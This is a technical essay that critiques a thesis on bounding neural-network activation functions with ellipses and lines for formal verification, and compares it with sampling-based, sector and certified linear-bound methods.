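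Many arcs of activation functions are close enough to parabolas for the argument to hold. The third corner of the triangle must be the point where the curve's tangent is parallel to its chord, because the Steiner ellipse's tangent at that corner is also parallel to the chord, as *Steiner ellipses* notes. For the sigmoid on [1, 3], the chord has slope 0.1108, and inverting the derivative gives x = 1.929 for the third corner.

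The Steiner ellipse of the curve's points at x = 1, 1.929 and 3 has centre (1.976, 0.852). Its equation gives values below 1 along the curve except at these three points, so it is the exact smallest ellipse around the whole arc. Khachiyan's algorithm would instead approximate the smallest ellipse around a set of samples. The same construction works for softplus on every symmetric interval [−L, L], where the third point is (0, ln 2).

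An S-shaped curve on a symmetric interval needs four points. For tanh on [−2, 2] the smallest ellipse has its centre at the origin, because the arc is unchanged by a half-turn. Let p = (2, 0.964) be the right endpoint and q = (0.907, 0.720) the point on the right half where the tangent is parallel to the chord. The ellipse with

A⁻¹ = ppᵀ + qqᵀ

passes through p, q and their mirror images −p and −q. It is the smallest ellipse around those four points, and the rest of the arc lies inside it.

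These shortcuts require checking that the ellipse contains the arc. The check fails for a curve that bends sharply in two places, like the sides and top of a trapezoid, and an S-shaped curve on an uneven interval has no symmetry to exploit. In these cases, an implementer can still avoid Khachiyan's algorithm by using an exact method for the samples, such as the recursive one in *Smallest enclosing disks (balls and ellipsoids)* (Welzl, 1991). It sets aside a random point and finds the smallest ellipse around the others. If that ellipse contains the point, it is the answer. If not, the point must lie on the boundary of the smallest ellipse around all the points, and the method repeats the search with that condition added. The expected running time is proportional to the number of points.

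At most five points determine the smallest enclosing ellipse in the plane, so the recursion ends in small problems. Gärtner and Schönherr (1997), in *Smallest Enclosing Ellipses*, derive explicit formulas for them. Three boundary points give the Steiner ellipse, and five determine a unique conic. The four-point case is harder because the ellipse can have irrational coefficients even when the points have whole-number coordinates. In that case, they test whether a further point would lie inside the ellipse without computing the ellipse itself. CGAL, a library of geometric algorithms, includes a class for the smallest enclosing ellipse of points in the plane.

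### From the ellipse to two lines

Whichever method produced the ellipse, finding its tangents takes only arithmetic. For the sigmoid on [1, 3], an interval that the thesis also uses as an example, the entries of the matrix are

A₁₁ = 18.45, A₁₂ = −161.2 and A₂₂ = 1467.7.

Its eigenvalues are 0.740 and 1485. Each semi-axis has length 1/√λ, where λ is the matching eigenvalue, so the long semi-axis is 1.163 and the short one 0.0259. The long axis lies along the eigenvector for the smaller eigenvalue and has slope 0.1099.

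Monteiro da Silva uses the semi-axes, the centre and the angle of rotation to write the ellipse as a general conic,

Ax² + Bxy + Cy² + Dx + Ey + F = 0,

in which the capital letters are now single numbers. Differentiating both sides with respect to x, with y treated as a function of x, gives the slope at any point on the boundary:

dy/dx = −(2Ax + By + D)/(Bx + 2Cy + E).

The bounding lines are the tangents at the two ends of the short axis. For this ellipse they are

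y = 0.8523 + 0.1099(x − 1.976) ± 0.0261.

The thesis labels the ellipse's axes inconsistently, so anyone implementing its formulas should check which axis is which. The text assigns a to the largest eigenvalue, which makes a the short semi-axis, but then calls the ends of that axis the vertices and takes the tangents at the co-vertices. Taken literally, this puts the tangents at the ends of the long axis, with a slope of about −9.1, and they don't bound the curve from above or below. The formula for the co-vertices also has an a where it should have a b.

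The two lines can be found without the conic. The tangent to an ellipse at the end of one axis is parallel to the other axis, so the two lines, which touch the ellipse at the ends of its short axis, have the same slope as the long axis. The centre and short semi-axis then determine their heights.

The short axis isn't quite the right place to draw the tangents either. It gives the pair with the smallest perpendicular distance between them, whereas the looseness of a bound on the neuron's output depends on the vertical distance. The pair of parallel tangents with the smallest vertical distance comes straight from the matrix, without eigenvalues or differentiation:

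y = c₂ − (A₁₂/A₂₂)(x − c₁) ± 1/√A₂₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the coordinates of the centre. These lines touch the ellipse directly above and below its centre. For the sigmoid on [1, 3] they are almost identical to the thesis's lines, because the ellipse is long, thin and nearly flat. The difference grows for steep curves. Monteiro da Silva also bounds the exponential function, as part of the softmax that turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities. For eˣ on [0, 5], the tangents at the ends of the short axis have slope 35.8 and a vertical gap of 108.7. The formula above gives a slope of 26.3 and a gap of 93.1.

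Tangents to the ellipse can usefully replace it, but are redundant if the verifier keeps the ellipse. For tanh, the thesis intersects the ellipse with the region between its two tangents and with a box given by the input and output ranges. The ellipse already lies between its tangents, so those two inequalities exclude no points, yet each adds a variable and an equation to the verifier's problem. The box can still cut off the ends of the ellipse. For softplus, Monteiro da Silva instead pairs the ellipse with the chord, which cuts off part of it.

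### Parallel lines

The two lines are always parallel, because both follow the long axis. A well-known family of verifiers uses parallel lines for a different reason. These verifiers represent the possible values in a layer as a zonotope, the set of points reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. The usual way to pass such a set through an activation function is to write the output as

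y = sx + μ + δe, with −1 ≤ e ≤ 1,

where e is a new variable for that neuron. This describes the band between two lines of slope s, at a vertical distance δ above and below their middle line. The width of the band cannot vary with x, so lines with different slopes don't fit this form.

Monteiro da Silva's verifier uses constrained zonotopes, which add linear equations between the multipliers and can therefore represent any pair of bounding lines, parallel or not. This includes the area-minimising lines, which have separate slopes. The lines read from the ellipse are always parallel. In this verifier, the ellipse method therefore prevents each line from being tilted separately, without providing the simpler representation that a plain zonotope would offer.

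Even for a verifier that needs parallel lines, the ellipse leaves them farther apart than necessary. When the smallest ellipse is the Steiner ellipse of the endpoints and one other point, the distance between its tangents parallel to the chord is a third greater than the distance between the chord and the parallel tangent to the curve. One of the ellipse's tangents touches the curve, but the other lies beyond the chord and does not. Sliding each line towards the curve until it touches, without changing its slope, removes the excess. Kern and colleagues apply the same shift in SLiR. For the sigmoid on [1, 3], this reduces the vertical gap from 0.0522 to 0.0400, almost entirely by raising the lower line until it meets the curve at x = 1.

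## How much slack each enclosure leaves around one neuron

Over a short interval, any smooth curve that bends looks like part of a parabola, so one parabolic arc can serve as a common test for all the enclosures. Let the interval have midpoint m and half-width h, and write each point as m + hs, with s between −1 and 1. To a good approximation,

f(m + hs) ≈ f(m) + f′(m)hs + f″(m)h²s²/2.

Subtracting the chord puts both endpoints at height zero. Dividing by −f″(m)h²/2 then gives the arc y = 1 − s² on [−1, 1]. These operations scale every area by the same factor, so they don't change how the enclosures rank by area. Multiplying an area on this arc by |f″(m)|h³/2 gives the area on the original curve.

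For the sigmoid on [1, 3] that multiplier is 0.0400. The best two lines leave an area of 2 on the standard arc, so the predicted area for the sigmoid is 2 × 0.0400 = 0.080, and the true area is 0.078. Because the multiplier contains the cube of the interval's width, halving the pre-activation interval leaves about an eighth of the area.

### The parabolic arc

The table gives the area of each enclosure of y = 1 − x² between x = −1 and x = 1, where x again stands for s. The last column gives that area minus the area of the convex hull, which every convex enclosure must contain.

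| Enclosure | Area | Avoidable area |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 1.33 | 0 |
| Chord and tangents at x = ±1/2 | 1.50 | 0.17 |
| Ellipse, cut by the chord | 1.81 | 0.47 |
| Chord and midpoint tangent | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Chord and both endpoint tangents | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Ellipse alone | 2.28 | 0.95 |
| Two lines read from the ellipse | 2.67 | 1.33 |

Turning the arc y = x² and its smallest ellipse upside down gives the ellipse for this arc:

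(3/4)x² + (9/4)(y − 1/3)² ≤ 1.

The ellipse's highest and lowest points are at y = 1 and y = −1/3. The horizontal lines through these points enclose an area of 8/3, a third more than the area between the best two lines, y = 1 and the chord y = 0.

Keeping the ellipse is better if the verifier also adds the chord. The ellipse alone is looser than the best two lines because its lower half extends below the chord, where the curve never goes. Cutting off that half leaves an area of 1 + 4π/(9√3), or about 1.81, roughly a tenth less than the two lines enclose.

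Adding a third line reduces the area more than using the ellipse does. Replacing the midpoint tangent with tangents at x = ±1/2 lowers the area to 1.50. In general, k well-spaced tangents and the chord enclose an area of 4/3 + 2/(3k²), and the area enclosed by the ellipse and the chord lies between the values for k = 1 and k = 2. The difference is clearest at the ends of the interval. At x = 1 the true output is 0, but the midpoint tangent allows values up to 1, the ellipse up to 2/3 and the tangent at x = 1/2 only up to 1/4. The extra line also keeps the verifier's problem linear, whereas the ellipse requires a cone program.

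Where the tangents touch the curve matters as much as how many there are. The tangents at the two endpoints meet at (0, 2), well above the arc, and enclose exactly as much area as the single tangent at the midpoint. The thesis's line-fitting program for softplus produces this endpoint arrangement.

The interval [−2, 2] is wide enough for softplus to depart from a parabola, which changes the order slightly. The ellipse cut by the chord encloses an area of 1.57, while the thesis's chord and endpoint tangents enclose 1.52. The two lines read from the ellipse, which Monteiro da Silva preferred for flat-sided sets in the simulations, enclose about 2.3. Some of the advantage that the thesis finds for curved sets over flat-sided ones may therefore come from this poor choice of lines.

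All these areas leave out the range of the neuron's output, which most verifiers get without extra work. The standard arc can't include it, because subtracting the chord removes the slope that the range depends on. For the sigmoid on [1, 3], restricting the output to [0.731, 0.953] reduces the area between the best two lines from 0.078 to 0.073 and the area between the ellipse's lines from 0.104 to 0.097, so the ratio between them barely changes.

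### An S-shaped curve

Results for a parabola don't apply to an interval where the curve changes the direction in which it bends. Tanh on [−2, 2] is a convenient test, because its half-turn symmetry makes the ellipse easy to compute. The upper edge of its convex hull is tangent to the curve at x = 0.770, which *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (2024) calls the tie point.

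The table's second column applies only the input limits. The third also restricts the output to tanh's range on the interval, [−0.964, 0.964].

| Enclosure of tanh on [−2, 2] | Area | Area within the output range |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Ellipse and best two lines together | 1.42 | 1.29 |
| Best two lines | 1.59 | 1.32 |
| Ellipse | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Two lines read from the ellipse | 2.06 | 1.80 |

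The whole ellipse has an area of 1.775, of which 1.72 lies between the input limits. On this curve it encloses more area than the best two lines, even before the verifier applies the output range. The chord can't be used to tighten the ellipse because it crosses the curve at zero. The ellipse is especially loose at the ends. At x = 2 it allows outputs from 0.964 to 1.177, although the only true value is 0.964.

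Monteiro da Silva argues the opposite, that an ellipse is better here because nonlinear shapes fit both of tanh's bends more closely than lines do. The ellipse does fit more closely than the lines derived from it, which enclose a fifth more area, but not more closely than the best two lines.

A verifier could use the ellipse together with the best two lines. Without the output limits, adding the ellipse reduces the area from 1.59 to 1.42, a useful gain. With those limits, it reduces the area only from 1.32 to 1.29, because the ellipse mostly removes corners that the output range already excludes. It also adds a curved constraint for every neuron.

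### Why an ellipse's own tangents remove nothing

Monteiro da Silva acknowledges that the ellipse would be sufficient on its own for tanh, but says that adding its two tangents makes the set more precise. A short calculation for the parabolic arc shows why these redundant lines can't do so. Let q stand for (3/4)x² + (9/4)(y − 1/3)², so that the ellipse is the set where q ≤ 1. Then

1 − y = (1/3)(1 − q) + (3/4)(y − 1)² + x²/4.

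Inside the ellipse, every term on the right is at least zero, so y ≤ 1. That is the upper tangent, and the ellipse inequality already implies it. The lower tangent follows in the same way from

y + 1/3 = (1/3)(1 − q) + (3/4)(y + 1/3)² + x²/4.

Changing coordinates can turn this ellipse into any other while keeping its tangent lines tangent, so the result holds for every ellipse. This includes the thesis's enlarged ellipses, as long as the lines come from the enlarged version.

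The gain in precision that the thesis attributes to the lines must come from the range limits, which it imposes in the same step. For tanh on [−2, 2], the input limits reduce the ellipse's area from 1.775 to 1.72, the output limits reduce it to 1.59, and adding the two tangents leaves it at 1.59.

A line helps only if it cuts into the ellipse, which is most likely when it touches the activation function where the ellipse fits loosely. When the curve bends only one way, the chord is the obvious candidate. The midpoint tangent doesn't help there, because on a parabola it is already tangent to the ellipse. For SiLU, Monteiro da Silva offers a choice between one fitted upper line and two lines read from the ellipse. On [−4, 4] the fitted line is the chord, which removes area. The two-line option adds constraints without removing any more area.

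### Sectors and semidefinite programs

An ellipse is one kind of quadratic constraint, an inequality involving x², xy, y², x, y and a constant. Researchers used other kinds for neural networks several years before the thesis. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, took the idea from control theory and wrote each constraint on a neuron's input x and output y as

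[x y 1] Q [x y 1]ᵀ ≥ 0,

where Q is a symmetric 3×3 matrix. The standard example is the sector bound,

(y − αx)(y − βx) ≤ 0,

which confines the graph to the region between two lines through the origin. Tanh lies in the sector with α = 0 and β = 1. ReLU lies exactly on the boundary of that sector, and adding y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x gives an exact description of it.

Unlike a disc or an ellipse, a sector is not convex. It consists of two wedges that meet at a point, so a cone program can't use it directly. Fazlyab and colleagues use a semidefinite program instead, in which the solver adjusts a matrix subject to a condition on the signs of its eigenvalues. The argument behind it, known as the S-procedure, has the same form as the tangent identities. Collect the network's inputs, all its neurons' outputs and the number 1 into a vector ξ. Every constraint on the inputs or on a neuron then takes the form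 ξᵀMᵢξ ≥ 0. To prove that an output y is at most b, the solver looks for multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

Σ λᵢ ξᵀMᵢξ + 2(y − b) ≤ 0 for every ξ whose last entry is 1.

The sum is never negative on a real run of the network, so y − b can't be positive. Minimising b gives the best bound we can prove this way.

Fazlyab and colleagues give a formula that adapts a sector to the pre-activation interval. For tanh on [−2, 2], it gives α = 0.482 and β = 1, and the sector's two wedges have a total area of 2.07, about the same as for the lines read from the ellipse. Limiting the output to tanh's range reduces this to 1.00, which is less than the area of the convex hull, but the sector is still no better than the hull. For a single neuron considered alone, the input-output pairs that a semidefinite relaxation allows form a convex set, which must contain the whole hull. Area is therefore a fair way to compare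 convex enclosures with one another, but it makes a sector look tighter than it is.

The comparison is more reliable on an interval to one side of zero, where the sector is a single convex wedge. The sector is loose there because both its lines must still pass through the origin. On [1, 3], the sector for tanh has an area of 1.72, ten times the 0.17 between the chord and the midpoint tangent, the lines that *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* uses. Even with the output limits, the sector has more than twice the area between those lines.

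Sigmoid has the same problem. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, write its basic sector as

(y − 0.5)(0.25x + 0.5 − y) ≥ 0

and call it very conservative. On [−2, 2] it covers an area of 1.00, compared with 0.22 for the best two lines. They replace it with two sectors, one positioned for each bend of the curve, which doubles the number of inequalities. Fazlyab and colleagues had similarly suggested intersecting several sectors, and illustrated the idea with three around tanh.

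Quadratic constraints can also relate pairs of neurons, as Fazlyab and colleagues do. If two neurons use tanh, the difference between their outputs has the same sign as the difference between their inputs and is no larger in magnitude. Adding this as a quadratic inequality doesn't shrink the region around either neuron, but it rules out combinations of values that separate enclosures would allow. Newton and Papachristodoulou leave these constraints out because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, and because linking distant layers destroys the sparse structure that makes their method fast.

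Sectors are still in use for networks that control physical systems. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction--Diffusion PDEs* (2026) computes a local sector for each tanh neuron, after propagating interval bounds through the layers to find its pre-activation interval. An alternative removes the need for those intervals. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) proposes algebraic functions that closely resemble softplus and tanh. In *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), the substitute for tanh is

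y = cx/√(1 + c²x²), with c = 1.171.

Polynomial equations and inequalities describe this function exactly, so a controller trained with it needs no enclosure at this step. For an existing tanh network, the description must also cover the difference between this function and tanh, which reaches about 0.044 in each direction.

### Quadratic constraints fitted to the curve

A verifier can fit several quadratic constraints directly to the activation function instead of starting from a sector, just as the thesis fits its one ellipse. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, May 2026) describes such a method. It samples points on and off the curve, then solves a small optimisation problem to find a quadratic function that is positive on the curve and negative at as many of the outside points as possible. The boundary can be any conic,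 including a hyperbola that follows one bend of the curve closely while other constraints bound the rest.

The fit uses only samples, so Khalife and colleagues then check each candidate over the whole interval, using polynomial approximations to tanh with known error bounds. They keep a candidate only if a solver can write the relevant polynomials in terms of sums of squares, which certifies that the candidate is nonnegative everywhere, even allowing for the approximation errors.

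For tanh, they work on [−20, 20]. They fit candidates on four overlapping pieces of the left half, two to bound the curve from above and two from below, and obtain the rest by symmetry. Adding the limit 1 − y² ≥ 0 gives nine constraints, which they apply to every neuron in a semidefinite program of the kind Fazlyab and colleagues introduced.

The tests of the family covered tanh networks with random weights, with 100 networks for each of 27 combinations of input size, depth and width. The most informative comparison kept the networks and the semidefinite program the same but replaced the nine constraints with two generic ones, the sector from 0 to 1 and the limit on y. This made the output intervals 38.7% to 94.8% wider. Only the description of the activation function changed, so the difference must come from how tight that description is.

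The results against other verifiers were more mixed. NNV, which uses star sets, gave intervals 35.5% to 103.8% wider than the nine constraints did, and CORA, which uses zonotopes, gave intervals 10.0% to 36.4% wider. α-CROWN gave narrower intervals than the nine constraints on networks with 16 neurons per layer, by 7.9% on average and up to 24.5% in the deepest networks. With 64 neurons per layer, its intervals were wider in every configuration, by up to 26.6%.

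The extra constraints are expensive. The table gives average times in seconds for networks with 40 inputs and 64 neurons per layer.

| Method | 2 hidden layers | 6 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine fitted constraints | 17.67 | 378.0 |
| Two generic constraints | 2.55 | 17.6 |
| NNV | 1.79 | 22.3 |
| α-CROWN | 3.29 | 21.7 |
| CORA | 0.040 | 0.123 |

α-CROWN ran on a graphics processor and the others on a desktop computer, so its times are not directly comparable. Even so, the time for the nine constraints clearly grows much faster with depth.

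Random weights may also exaggerate the benefit. On a trained aircraft controller with 27 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, Khalife and colleagues' bounds were on average 6.4% tighter than NNV's and only 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's. Computing them took 28.5 seconds, compared with 18.6 for NNV and 3.6 for α-CROWN.

The nine constraints are at a disadvantage to the thesis's ellipse because each must hold over the whole of [−20, 20], while the ellipse adapts to each neuron's interval. For a neuron confined to [1, 3], the chord is the best lower line, but it rises above tanh just beyond x = 3, so a family valid on [−20, 20] can't include it. Khalife and colleagues' formulation allows a different family for each neuron and can add limits on each neuron's input and output, but fitting and certifying a new family for every interval would add to the running time.

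## Making bounds from sampled points valid

A constraint that holds at every sample can still fail between samples, so Khalife and colleagues check each fitted constraint over the whole interval. Neither procedure in the Lisbon thesis includes this check. If the curve crosses a bounding line or leaves the ellipse between samples, a verifier can report a false property as proved.

### A false proof from a fitted line

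An example is softplus on [−2, 2], sampled at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The thesis's program makes one lower line pass through the left endpoint, (−2, 0.1269), and raises its slope until it meets another sample. Because softplus is convex, the line always meets the next sample first, here (−1, 0.3133). Its slope is then 0.1863, steeper than the tangent at −2, which has slope 0.1192. Between the two samples the line is a chord of softplus, so it lies above the curve. At x = −1.5 the line has height 0.2201 and softplus is 0.2014, so the line is 0.0187 too high to be a lower bound.

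Suppose the network then computes y = softplus(x) − 0.1863x and must satisfy y ≥ 0.49. The line gives y ≥ 0.4995, so the verifier reports the property as proved. But at x = −1.5, y is 0.481. More samples reduce the error but don't remove it, because the line always passes through two neighbouring samples.

The program for the sigmoid has the same fault. On [1, 3] its lower line is the chord between the endpoints, which is valid because both endpoints are samples. Its upper line is the lowest at the midpoint of all lines that lie on or above every sample. With an even number of samples, this line passes through the two samples on either side of the midpoint, and the curve rises above it between them. With an odd number, the midpoint is a sample, and lines through it with a range of slopes leave the same area. The tangent is one of these lines, but the simplex method returns a corner of the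 feasible region, where the line again passes through two neighbouring samples.

### How far to shift a line

The repair is to move the line outward by the most that the curve can stray between samples. Let a and b = a + h be neighbouring samples, let c be the chord of f between them, and let L be a line that is at or above f at both. Then L is also at or above c throughout the gap, since both are straight. Now suppose that the second derivative of f is never larger than M in size, and consider

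f(x) − c(x) − M(x − a)(b − x)/2.

The second derivative of this expression is f″(x) + M, which is never negative, so the expression is convex. It is zero at a and b, so it can't be positive between them. The product (x − a)(b − x) is at most h²/4, which gives

f(x) ≤ c(x) + h²M/8 ≤ L(x) + h²M/8.

Therefore, if the samples include both ends of the interval, raising L by h²M/8 makes it a valid upper line, and lowering a fitted lower line by the same amount makes it a valid lower line.

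*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derives the value of M for softplus and sigmoid. The value for tanh follows from the one for sigmoid, because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1 has second derivative 8σ″(2x). SiLU's second derivative is largest at zero. The table gives the shift on [−2, 2] for two sample counts.

| Function | M | Shift, 11 samples | Shift, 101 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
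| Sigmoid | 0.0963 | 0.0019 | 0.000019 |
| Softplus | 0.25 | 0.0050 | 0.000050 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.000100 |
| Tanh | 0.770 | 0.0154 | 0.000154 |

In the softplus example, h = 1 and the shift is 0.25/8 = 0.0313, more than the 0.0187 needed. The lowered line gives y ≥ 0.468, so the verifier correctly returns "unknown" for the requirement y ≥ 0.49. The chord above softplus needs no shift.

### Enlarging an ellipse

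When Khachiyan's algorithm stops early, scaling the ellipse by the farthest sample's distance D instead of 2 brings every sample inside. For D = 2.03, this multiplies both semi-axes by √(2.03/2), an increase of about 0.75%. The scaling works for any weights that give an invertible covariance matrix, so even a run that stops far too early produces an ellipse that contains every sample, although the ellipse is too large.

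The gaps between samples need a further margin. An ellipse is convex, so it contains the chord between neighbouring samples, and the curve stays within a vertical distance δ = h²M/8 of that chord. Measure the distance from the centre to a point z as √((z − c)ᵀA(z − c)), where c is now the centre, so that the boundary lies at distance 1. A vertical step of δ has length δ√A₂₂ in this measure. By the triangle inequality, no point on the curve is farther from the centre than

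1 + δ√A₂₂.

Multiplying both semi-axes by this factor encloses the whole curve. For the sigmoid on [1, 3], √A₂₂ is about 38.3, so the factor is 1.018 with 11 samples and 1.0002 with 101. The factor hardly depends on the width of the interval. For N evenly spaced samples on a parabolic arc, it is 1 + 1.5/(N − 1)² at any width.

### The corrections in the thesis

The MATLAB function that Monteiro da Silva used to compute the ellipses sometimes returned wrong semi-axes when the samples lay almost on a straight line. To correct this, the method fits a regression line to the samples and sums their distances from it. If the sum is below 0.02, it replaces one or both semi-axes, using 0.001 for a and 0.01 for b. Monteiro da Silva chose these values and the threshold by trial and error.

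Fixed values can't suit every interval. For the sigmoid on [1.99, 2.01], the smallest ellipse has a short semi-axis of about 0.0000027, so 0.001 is more than 300 times too large, although the slack is still small in absolute terms. The number of samples also affects whether the method replaces the semi-axes, because the threshold applies to a sum. For the sigmoid on [1.9, 2.1], the sum is about 0.01 with 101 samples, so the method would replace the semi-axes, but about 0.1 with 1,001 samples, so it would not.

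In the next correction, Monteiro da Silva enlarges the ellipse in steps until the samples lie between the tangents at the ends of both axes. Each step increases a by between 0.3% and 3%, depending on its leading digit, and b by between 0.5% and 5%.

This guarantee covers only the samples, not the curve between them. A step may overshoot by enough to cover the gaps, but an ellipse that passes the first check gets no margin. The stopping condition is also too weak for a verifier that keeps the ellipse as a constraint. As the thesis describes it, the loop ends when the rectangle formed by the four tangents contains the samples. The rectangle's corners lie outside the ellipse, so the ellipse could still exclude a sample. Monteiro da Silva recognises that a sample can lie between the tangents but outside the ellipse, and lengthens b for this reason, but the stopping condition does not check for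 it.

For some activation functions, Khachiyan's algorithm ran indefinitely. The thesis's version stops after 20 seconds if the latest change in the weights is below 20. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so in exact arithmetic the change can't exceed √2 and the second condition is always true. For the exponential function on intervals that start above 18, the algorithm stops after one iteration, because Monteiro da Silva found that the error grew afterwards and then stayed constant.

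Rounding is the likely cause. The exponential of 18 is about 66 million, and the algorithm squares such values, so the matrix entries range from 1 to more than 4 × 10¹⁵. That is close to the largest ratio at which double-precision arithmetic can add two numbers without losing the smaller one. The thesis also replaces the matrix inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which exists even for a singular matrix. This prevents a crash but doesn't recover the digits lost to rounding.

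A change of coordinates would handle both the steep curves and the nearly straight ones. Subtracting the chord and rescaling both axes gives samples whose width and height are close to 1, and the smallest ellipse around them maps back to the smallest ellipse around the original samples. The final scaling by D and the margin for gaps would then make the ellipse valid no matter when the loop stopped, apart from rounding error.

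Monteiro da Silva also tested the finished method by sampling. In an experiment with a neural controller, 1,000 points from the initial set stayed inside the computed sets at every step. Such a test can expose an unsound enclosure, but passing it doesn't prove soundness.

### Fitting first and proving afterwards

Sampling is a good way to find a line, as long as a separate step proves the line valid. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) starts with much the same linear program as the thesis. Its worked example bounds the sigmoid from above on [−1, 3.5], with samples at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. The solution is the line through the middle two samples, y = 0.511 + 0.204x. The paper prints 0.649 + 0.104x, but that line passes below the sample at 1.5. Between the middle samples, the curve rises above the correct line by up to 0.0160, so the shift of h²M/8 = 0.0188 is slightly more than needed.

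LinSyn estimates this violation with a local optimiser. The estimate is usually within 10⁻⁸ of the true value, but a local search can miss the worst point. LinSyn therefore raises the line by the estimate plus a small margin, then calls dReal, a solver for formulas with functions such as exponentials. dReal looks for a point where the line is less than a tolerance δ above the curve. It bounds the gap over the whole interval and splits the interval wherever the bound is inconclusive. If dReal rules out every piece, the line is valid. Otherwise LinSyn raises the line by 10⁻⁶ and tries again.

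The initial margin is 10⁻⁶ + 2δ, with δ = 10⁻⁷ in the experiments. Some margin is needed because the gap is zero where a line touches the curve, and dReal can't distinguish a zero gap from a small violation.

The method needs only a formula for the activation function, and it also works for functions of two variables, which some text networks use. Fitting a pair of lines and proving that they are valid bounds typically takes less than a hundredth of a second. On an image classifier with 2,608 Swish neurons, Paulsen and Wang proved 76% of the cases in 796 seconds, while AutoLiRPA, an established library, proved 34% in 15 seconds.

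The higher success rate comes from bounding Swish as a whole. AutoLiRPA bounded x and σ(x) separately and then bounded their product, which ignores that σ(x) depends on x. On [−1.5, 5.5], the resulting lower line falls to −1.32 at the right endpoint, where Swish is 5.48.

A proof doesn't require a solver if the derivative is bounded. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, fit a quadratic function to ten samples by least squares, then measure its error on a much finer grid. They bound how fast the error can change and choose the grid spacing so that it moves by less than 0.001 between grid points. Adding 0.001 to the largest error on the grid and subtracting it from the smallest gives a band that contains the whole curve.

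For tanh on [−2, 2], the quadratic term is zero by symmetry, so the fit is the line y = 0.575x. The error changes by at most 0.575 per unit of x, so Kochdumper and colleagues' rule needs about 2,300 grid points. The second-derivative formula guarantees the same precision with only 41, because its error shrinks with the square of the spacing rather than in proportion to it, as with a first-derivative bound.

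*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) takes the same two steps for geometric transformations of an image. It fits piecewise linear constraints at sampled transformations, then uses a limit on steepness to make the constraints valid for the transformations between the samples.

### Computing the shift for any slope

LinSyn has to prove separately that each new line is a valid bound, which takes a lot of computation if a verifier wants to try many slopes. SLiR, the June 2026 program by Kern and colleagues, avoids these separate proofs. For each slope a it tries, it sets the intercept to the maximum of f(x) − ax, which it computes with an exact formula for sigmoid and tanh.

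Swish, GELU (a similar function common in language models) and Mish (another smooth relative of ReLU) have no such formula. SLiR encloses each of these functions once between two piecewise linear functions. It first joins points on the curve with chords, making each as long as it can while keeping the error near 10⁻⁴. Ordinary numerical routines are sufficient for this step because the chords don't have to be valid bounds yet. SLiR then calculates a guaranteed limit on each chord's error and shifts the chord by that amount. To find the intercept for a given slope, it only has to check the ends of the shifted pieces.

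The guaranteed limit comes from a method that Piyavskii published in 1972. It requires a Lipschitz constant, a number that the function's steepness never exceeds. Lines of that steepness rise from each evaluated point and form a ceiling over the curve, with a peak between each pair of neighbouring points. The method evaluates the function beneath the highest peak, which lowers the ceiling there, and repeats. SLiR stops when the highest peak is within 10⁻⁴ of the curve or after 1,000 rounds, and uses the height of that peak as the limit. The bound is therefore still sound if the method stops early, but it is looser.

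Kern and colleagues tighten the ceiling by using a separate Lipschitz constant for each part of the function and by accounting for the slope of the chord exactly instead of adding its size to the constant. Together, these changes have little effect on the final verification results. On the Mish network for handwritten digits, they raised the number of images proved safe from 62 to 63 before SLiR tuned its slopes for the output, and from 64 to 66 afterwards.

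If a function's second derivative has a known bound M on its absolute value, h²M/8 would give the shift for a chord of length h without a search. For Swish, M = 0.5, so chords of length 0.04 would keep the shift at 10⁻⁴. However, Piyavskii's method needs less information about the function, and SLiR's chords can be longer where the curve is nearly straight.

SLiR also considers only slopes found along the matching edge of the convex hull. A line with a slope outside that range is always looser than some line within it, except possibly at one endpoint. SLiR can safely estimate the range from samples. An error could exclude a useful slope, but the intercept would still make the chosen line valid.

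Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with LinSyn on 100 images per network. The table gives SLiR's results before it tuned any slopes for the output. LogLog is the S-shaped function 1 − e^(−eˣ).

| Network | Proved by LinSyn | Proved by SLiR | LinSyn, seconds | SLiR, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, GELU | 72 | 72 | 1,345 | 647 |
| Digits, LogLog | 23 | 23 | 1,393 | 308 |
| Digits, Swish | 76 | 76 | 1,338 | 567 |
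| CIFAR-10, GELU | 20 | 20 | 1,803 | 466 |
| CIFAR-10, LogLog | 27 | 26 | 1,017 | 173 |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 23 | 23 | 1,747 | 434 |

The verdicts are almost identical, so SLiR's piecewise linear enclosure loses very little precision. The times are less certain, because Kern and colleagues had to replace one of LinSyn's software libraries before they could run LinSyn.

Exact formulas are still preferable where they exist. Kern and colleagues ran SLiR on the sigmoid and tanh networks, once with the formulas and once with the piecewise linear enclosure. After tuning, both versions proved 21 images safe on the tanh network, but the formulas took 4,953 seconds and the enclosure took 11,364. On the sigmoid network, the formulas proved 33 images safe and the enclosure proved 31.

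### Rounding errors

All these shifts are valid in exact arithmetic, but floating-point rounding can make them invalid. Because a tangent touches the curve, rounding its intercept the wrong way is enough to make it cross. For numbers near 1, a single rounding error is at most about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 10⁻⁷ in single precision. LinSyn's margin of 10⁻⁶ would cover a few such errors, but rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, and near e¹⁸ consecutive single-precision numbers are 4 apart.

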